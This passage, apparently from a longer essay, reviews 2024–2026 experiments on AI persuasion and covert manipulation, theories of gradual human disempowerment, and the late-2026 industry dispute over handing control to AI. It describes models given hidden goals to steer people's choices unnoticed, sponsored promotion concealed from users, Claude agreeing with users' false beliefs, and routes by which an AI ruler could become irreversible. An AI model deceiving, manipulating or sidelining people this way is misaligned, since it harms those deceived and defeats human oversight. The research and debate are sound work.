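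Objective list theories give the least certain comparison. Under the protector god, a chemist still spends ten years turning an idea from a dream into a drug. She deserves credit for most of the work, though she had help and holds a false belief about where the idea came from. Under the dictator, she knows the truth and could learn more chemistry than anyone alive today, but she has nothing left to discover. Which life is better depends on how much weight the list gives to achievement and to knowledge, and these theories have no agreed way to weigh them.

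## What experiments of 2024 to 2026 show about unnoticed influence by AI

The scenarios of the protector god and of the machine behind the arranged democracy both assume that an AI can change what people think and choose without their noticing. Researchers can partly test this assumption today. Many trials have measured how far an AI's arguments persuade people, but far fewer have also asked those people whether they realised what the AI was doing.

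### Reasons, selected facts and weaknesses

An AI can influence people by giving them reasons, by selecting the facts they hear or by exploiting their weaknesses. Suppose a voter named Leila asks an assistant about a plan for a new bridge, and the assistant's maker wants her to support the plan. The assistant could give her the traffic forecasts, the cost and the best arguments on each side. It could give her the same forecasts but leave out that the cost has doubled. Or it could exploit her fear of losing her friends by hinting that they will think less of her if she votes no.

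In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call influence rational persuasion if its goal is open and it relies on evidence that the person can examine. They call it manipulation if it bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Selecting which true facts to present can fall between the two. Leila could check every statement the assistant made and find them all true, but she could not weigh a fact she had never heard. A hidden ruler could exert much of its influence by selecting facts in this way, without lying.

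The Google DeepMind researchers also tested how much manipulative tactics add to an AI's influence. They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group discussed it with a Gemini 3 Pro model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. A second group's model also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that also favoured one side.

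On public policy, the model instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies, and the other model did so in 8.8%. Both changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The tactics helped in some comparisons about money and health, and the results in India differed from those in the other two countries. Everyone received one-sided information, so the study compares ways of presenting it and cannot show what people would have decided after hearing both sides.

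### Open argument and how long it lasts

There is strong evidence that AI can change minds by arguing openly. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponents, the odds that they moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If 40% of people moved towards a human opponent, for example, this increase in the odds would mean that about 55% moved towards GPT-4. Without the personal details, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

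That result, published in a journal in 2025, suggested that an AI would be much more persuasive if it knew its audience. A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal details add little. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The models shifted their ratings by about nine points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Personal details added only 0.43 points, and less than one point in every version tested.

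The two studies used different comparisons and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The larger study is better evidence about what a short profile adds. Its models were given details such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion, whereas a ruler that watched everybody would have far more information about each person.

The amount of information mattered much more than who received it. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of the features they studied would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. But 29.7% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make up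 information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

These conversations therefore mixed reasons with selected facts and errors, and people could hardly tell them apart. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that it had lied or made things up. An AI can argue openly and still lead people to a false belief without their noticing.

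In the same study, 6,923 people talked with AI systems or with human persuaders, who included professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. This advantage vanished when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, not through special insight into people's minds.

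Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, at a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the human persuaders' true effect by then could easily have been zero.

A change in a person's opinion is also a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study with 14,779 participants, reports that conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no sign that the conversations with the largest effects on attitudes also had the largest effects on behaviour. For a ruler that wanted obedience, changing many opinions might therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient.

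### Influence that people missed

People in these trials could see that the AI was arguing for something. An early experiment used a less obvious kind of influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

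*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how AI might influence people without their noticing. People who write with an AI tend to stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ones it offers. Because they still make choices throughout, they may well feel that the resulting opinion is their own, like the chemist in the protector god scenario who dreams of a drug.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both the influence and whether people noticed it. They had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

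| How people shopped | Chose a promoted book | Average score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

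Concealment made the chatbot less effective, but people still chose promoted books nearly twice as often as with the search engine. Only 14.6% of these chatbot users said they had noticed any bias. The published figures imply that about 12% of search engine users said the same, so hidden persuasion hardly made people more suspicious. The chatbot users who did notice bias could often name the promoted books.

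Most of this influence came from selecting and slanting facts. The chatbots described the promoted books warmly and the others coolly or with reservations, but they rarely invented facts.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people resented the influence. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could choose again after learning which books the researchers had promoted. In the three groups whose chatbots had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. Only 30% to 39% of people in each group had kept it at first, so about one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Most stood by their choice, perhaps because they did not mind the influence, or perhaps because of status quo bias, as in the experiments on the experience machine. People may also mind having a novel picked for them much less than having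 a government picked for them.

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. A more general warning may work better for politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that, in trials, reading a short warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot helped protect people. Under a protector god, nobody would know enough to give such a warning.

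*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people faced imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some had a neutral AI assistant, while others had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option.

In the decisions about personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, though its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. The hidden aim made a large difference by either set of figures. A version of the assistant that also used established psychological tactics did not lead to more harmful choices, so a hidden aim seems to have been enough, much as in the Google DeepMind trials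 on public policy.

Most people thought the manipulative assistants were helpful. For purchases, 86.8% found the manipulative assistant without special tactics helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. In their comments, 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 28.9% when the assistant used the tactics. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about hidden motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious. The study was also small, nobody could lose money, and the researchers measured the effect only straight after the conversation.

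People sometimes notice hidden influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of early experiments, describes a trial in which a chatbot put adverts into its answers. In the trial, 13% more participants said that the chatbot had influenced them than in a version without adverts.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The trial closest to the arranged democracy found very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

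For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or half a point. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

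The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never heard about it, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on work and money and had added features to encourage talk about the economy. The lack of opportunities only partly explains the small effect, because even people who heard the arguments changed their views by only about 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument, and people whose conversations offered more openings heard more of these remarks but didn't change their views any further.

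The chatbot's hidden persuasion raised suspicion slightly more than it changed opinions. On five-point scales, users of the covert chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than users of an ordinary one rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much and used it about as often during the trial.

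The shopping experiment had a far larger effect, probably because people had come for advice and had no fixed view about most of the books. This suggests hidden influence works best when someone asks for help with a choice they have not yet made. The political trial may understate what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, and the participants, who knew they were in a study, may have been more watchful than usual. But basic income was probably a fairly easy subject to change minds about, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive ones.

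### Influence that people ask for

Trials show what happens when researchers instruct an AI to influence people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use, where nobody had given such an instruction. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025.

The study uses "disempowerment" in a narrower sense than humanity's loss of influence over its future. A person is disempowered in this sense if they end up with false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation whether any of this has happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or someone might leave nearly every decision to it.

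| What the conversation could distort | Share of conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study, which also gives much higher rates for mild cases, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort somebody's beliefs. Problems were most common in conversations about relationships, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

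In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received higher ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values as a result. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave high ratings. They are probably the clearest real-world case of unnoticed influence, because they would presumably have stopped believing if they had noticed it.

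Claude had no hidden goal in these conversations. Users typically asked it what to do, who was right or what to write, and accepted the answer with little resistance. In the most common pattern of distorted belief, Claude agreed with what the person already thought. It was not selecting facts for a purpose or deliberately exploiting a weakness, though the people involved were often vulnerable. These conversations suggest that a ruling AI might not have to take away people's judgement, since some would choose to let it judge for them and enjoy doing so.

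The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs with a friend or a search engine. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time and could not follow anyone afterwards. Problems became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

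### From a chatbot to a ruler

These results support a modest version of the premise. Current AI systems can steer small choices that people want help with, and most people do not notice. They can also change political opinions by arguing openly for several minutes, but the one long trial of hidden political persuasion barely changed anyone's views. How much more a ruling superintelligence could do depends on which of today's limits would still apply to it.

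More than a billion people use AI, so even a tiny effect on each of them could matter. Suppose half of a country's 40 million voters use the same assistant, and it secretly switches one in a hundred of those users from one side to the other. Those 200,000 switched votes would change the gap between the sides by 400,000, or one percentage point of the total, which could decide a close election but not a landslide. At present, assistants also have few opportunities to influence votes. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

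A ruler could get round some of these limits by being in charge. Today a slanted chatbot competes with newspapers, friends and other chatbots, and independent auditors can compare its answers with those of its rivals. If one machine controlled every assistant and news feed, it would have no competitors, and auditors would have to rely on computers it controlled. It could also create opportunities to influence people by choosing which subjects came up in the news.

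The fading of effects would be harder for a ruling AI to escape, though a patient one could manage it by repeating its persuasion. Suppose each conversation moves a person's opinion by ten points, and 60% of the accumulated change disappears within a month. If the AI repeats the conversation every month, the opinion will eventually settle at about 17 points above its starting level just after each conversation and 7 points above it just before the next. In the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, small nudges added up because nothing made them wear off. The real trial of hidden persuasion found no clear growth in influence over eight weeks.

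The artificial settings could bias the results either way. Researchers paid people to spend time on a political argument that most would never have started, which makes AI look more influential than it is in daily life. But the trials could also understate AI's influence, because most lasted minutes, none could give an AI years of access to somebody's life, and ethics rules prevented the researchers from doing serious harm.

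Steering a society is also different from changing one opinion. If a machine persuaded voters to support basic income, they might then elect a party whose other policies it opposed. It would have to foresee such consequences across thousands of decisions, and none of these trials tested whether an AI can do that. But a ruler like Asimov's Machines would need to deal with only a few opponents, not persuade everyone. Average effects on thousands of volunteers are weak evidence of what an AI could do to a few carefully chosen people at the right moment.

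Results for present models set no upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times as much would add about 3.2. But two versions of the same model that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so persuasiveness could rise faster than the estimates for computing power suggest. A superintelligence might also find kinds of influence that no researcher has thought to test.

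No limit on persuasion is known, but it could still be low. The same researchers point to theories that human psychology restricts how far anyone can be persuaded. Today's models beat expert debaters largely by supplying more information. A more intelligent machine could not gain much more this way, because people would still read at the same speed. To be much more persuasive, it would have to choose its words far better, and nobody knows how much difference that could make.

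## Giving up control gradually or by choice, 2025 to December 2026

An AI may end up in charge without force or hidden persuasion, because people might give up control themselves. They could do so in many small steps that nobody thinks of as giving up power, or through a handover, a deliberate transfer of decisions about society from people to AI. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone should want a handover.

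### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control in small steps. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though with terrible exceptions. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy something, and partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Every known society has depended on people in this way, so the influence of that dependence is easy to overlook.

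In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has earned some too. If AI could do nearly all of this work for less, wages would shrink, and most people would lose their jobs and their influence as customers.

That result could come about even if no company wanted it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a firm whose AI decided faster and better. Investors would prefer AI workers, which a company can copy, to people, who need years of training. Students would have less reason to learn a skill that AI might soon have, so human skills could start to decline before AI replaced them.

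Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed many states to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil can ignore their citizens more easily. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If machines also did the policing, it would not have to fear officers refusing orders or a crowd overthrowing it.

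In culture, the need for people has limited how much harm an idea can do, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper gives a small early example of machines passing on a pattern of behaviour, though it did little harm and people did most of the spreading. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in later models' training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

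Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An invented example shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's spending doubles from 70 to 140. If prices stay the same, people can buy twice as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 14%, and most businesses now serve other customers, mainly companies run by AI. But land is limited, and if its price rises tenfold with the economy, people can buy only a fifth as much land as before.

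The paper compares people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, which live off systems they neither understand nor influence. Butler's domestic animals lived in much the same way, but their owners wanted to keep them.

### How one loss speeds the next

Using politics to protect people from the economic effects of AI can make them more dependent on the state just when it has less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes half the jobs in a country, and the government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government now gets its money from AI companies instead of its citizens, who depend on it for their main source of income. Protesting could put that income at risk, while a strike would barely reduce the government's revenue.

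AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win rules that help them replace more workers. Voters could ask the government to protect them from the companies' influence on news and entertainment. Officials would then decide what people may see and hear, which would make it harder for voters to judge the officials. The paper uses these examples to argue that markets, governments and public opinion may not keep one another in check, because the links that let people use one system to correct another also let a failing system damage the rest.

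### Would people notice and stop it?

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, and on the whole people have found other work and become richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both. That is a reason this time might be different, but it doesn't establish that AI will replace people at nearly everything. If customers still want human nurses, teachers and actors, people will keep some income and influence.

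Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who saw what was happening and refused to go along with it would lose ground. A country that kept humans in charge of its army and economy could fall behind its rivals, and so could a company. The change might also look like success, since crime would fall, public services would improve and elections would continue, while politicians increasingly asked AI what laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track other figures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI.

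In their view, making each AI obedient would not be enough. Even if every system did exactly what its user asked, competition between users could still move society away from what people want.

The argument is less convincing about where the power would end up. AI companies would still have shareholders, who would presumably want to spend their profits on things people enjoy. A few people would be immensely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. The paper argues that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. But owners who cannot follow every decision can still collect dividends, and a politician in a hungry country could win votes by promising to tax them. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners lost control of AI too, along with the workers and voters.

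The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Unrest, falling demand or new laws might interrupt that advance. But workers and voters could already have lost much of their bargaining power by then, so the argument would matter even if the process stopped halfway.

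### Relief from deciding

Competition might push people to give up control, but some would do it for convenience. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and offers to spare people the fatigue of making decisions by choosing their dinner, job, partner and vote. Its choices would be better than theirs, so deciding for themselves would come to seem foolish. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot, except that the AI would be guardian to all of humanity.

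People would also get worse at making decisions through lack of practice, which could make handing them over hard to reverse. Suppose a manager makes the right decision 70% of the time and an AI does so 80% of the time. Handing her decisions to the AI would raise the share that are right by ten percentage points. But if she were right only 50% of the time after ten years without practice, taking her decisions back would lower that share by thirty points, even if the AI had not improved.

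Krook holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and recalls the American slave owners who defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy, which is a good reason to distrust a master's account of how slaves feel. The comparison with slavery is weaker for someone who asks an assistant to plan dinner, because they can stop asking. It fits better if they can no longer stop. Krook expects institutions to start preferring the AI's faster and more accurate decisions to human ones, so employers and officials might no longer accept decisions that people make for themselves.

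The offer would probably tempt many people. Some people already let Claude settle personal questions for them, and they tend to rate those conversations highly.

### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everybody dying. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who is more enthusiastic. If people built a godlike AI and established "to our own satisfaction" that its goals were right, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

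Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the industry's acceptance of machine rule in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," and argued that people in the industry accept machine rule because they think it inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as an essay, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are his own. Ball expects governments to make much of their AI policy in a rush from one emergency to the next, and he wants people to think about the longer term as well.

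Ball's main evidence was the labour market. He argued that believers in the consensus, if told about today's AI five or ten years ago, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is evidence against their timing, but weaker evidence against the outcome they expect. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do all of them, so a healthy labour market fits both views. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and said that if AI-run companies began to outcompete human-run ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

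On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees agreed. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. That figure is one observer's estimate, not a survey result.

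Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He would accept some limits on tasks too, for instance where AI builds the next AI with too little supervision, or where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). Axios stood by its report.

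Most of the earlier remarks that Mills lists fit Amodei's distinction. In February, for example, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. A passage in a 2024 essay fits less well. In it, he suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Those systems would be doing one of the main jobs of a government, even if they derived their standards from human values. But Amodei did not recommend such an economy.

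Amodei's rivals had already said they opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

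Elon Musk seems to think the choice will not be ours. Mills reports that Musk recently repeated his view of more than a decade that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", though he also supports technology that would boost human brains with computers. The image is gentler than Minsky's 1970 remark but no more informative about how the owner would behave. Labradors did not choose their owners, and people bred them to be useful and eager to please.

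Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". According to Castro, Altman had already warned the United Nations Security Council in September that increasingly autonomous systems might make decisions that people could not understand or control, and had argued for human control and international oversight of powerful AI.

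Oversight of the most powerful systems would help against an AI that seizes power, but less against gradual disempowerment, which would only require AI to be cheaper and somewhat better than people at most jobs. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned that key decisions across the world could soon pass from people to machines. International oversight would therefore also need to cover everyday decisions in companies and ministries.

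Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams thinks that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, but argues that no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of the dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence.

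### From better drivers to better rulers

People who favour giving AI more authority often use self-driving cars as their example. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Mills reports that they extend the argument to other decisions, saying that if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take control would be irrational or even unethical.

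The argument is a good one for cars. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles and self-driving cars have half as many. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 100 crashes and self-driving cars about 50, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. People also agree on what a crash is and want fewer of them.

Nobody could test a ruler of the whole world in this way, because there is no second world to compare it with. People also disagree about what a government should achieve. An AI might predict exactly how much a higher pension would cost young workers, but that would not settle how much the young should pay to support the old.

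Control is also different from trust, since a passenger who trusts a self-driving car completely still chooses where to go. The table applies the same questions to Amodei's three kinds of task, with a tax office as the example for software, and to government as a whole.

| | Who sets the aim? | How can people check the result? | Who can take the decision back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | The passenger | By counting crashes | The passenger or a regulator |
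| Designing a cancer drug | Researchers, for patients who want a cure | With trials | A regulator, which can withdraw the drug |
| Writing a tax office's software | The government | With tests, though few people may understand the code | The government, if it can still replace the software |
| Governing society | The AI, after a full handover | By standards that the AI may have influenced | Nobody, if the AI can refuse |

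The AI would be more like a civil service than a ruler if people kept setting the aims and could really reverse its decisions. A full handover removes both kinds of control, so good results on the first three rows are weak evidence for the fourth. Even an AI that ruled very well would dominate people in the republican sense.

Amodei's distinction works well for a single task, but handing over many tasks can amount to handing over government. Suppose a health ministry lets an AI forecast how many patients will need surgery. Later the AI also writes the waiting-list software, drafts the rules about who goes first, answers complaints and audits the results. The minister approves each step and may cancel any of them. Ten years on, nobody at the ministry can explain why one patient waits longer than another, and switching the system off would close the operating theatres for months. Nobody decided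 to let AI govern the hospitals, but the minister could now hardly use the legal right to take the decisions back.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar on a larger scale, that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The ministry could protect itself by keeping staff who can do the work and by running the hospitals without the AI for a week each year. That would cost money and temporarily lengthen waiting lists. Competing companies and countries would feel pressure to skip such exercises, so promises of human control would probably need to include a duty to practise it.

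### Consent from people whom the AI advises

A handover might seem acceptable if people freely agreed to it. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Alexander doesn't specify in his condition who must be satisfied, so a company's employees could meet it by satisfying themselves that their AI was trustworthy, without asking anybody else.

A vote would include everybody else, but many voters would ask an AI what to think. Suppose support for a handover rises from 45% to 60% over a year in which most people discuss it with their assistants. The assistants may have given them good reasons, or may have left out the reasons against. The experiments on persuasion suggest that most voters would not notice the omission, and their approval would look equally sincere either way. Krook argues that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely at all. So a large majority would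 not by itself make the consent valid, especially if the AI that stood to gain power had advised the voters.

The result of the vote would be more credible if voters could get information from people and systems that the future ruler did not control. Voters would also need a real chance to refuse, so the vote would have to take place before the country became unable to feed itself or run its hospitals without the AI.

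People could also consent for a limited time. A country might let an AI set its transport policy for five years, with control returning to humans automatically unless voters renewed the arrangement. The automatic return would help offset status quo bias. Trials like this would reveal ordinary mistakes, but they would be less useful against an AI that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

A permanent handover is harder to justify. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all their later freedom. A permanent handover would give up the later freedom of a whole people, including those who voted against it and those not yet born. Supporters could answer that human rule might also bind later generations, if it ended in a catastrophe that a wise AI would have prevented. That is a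 reason to accept some risk in a temporary handover, but it would support a permanent one only if people had good evidence, from a source other than the AI asking to rule, that they could never safely govern themselves.
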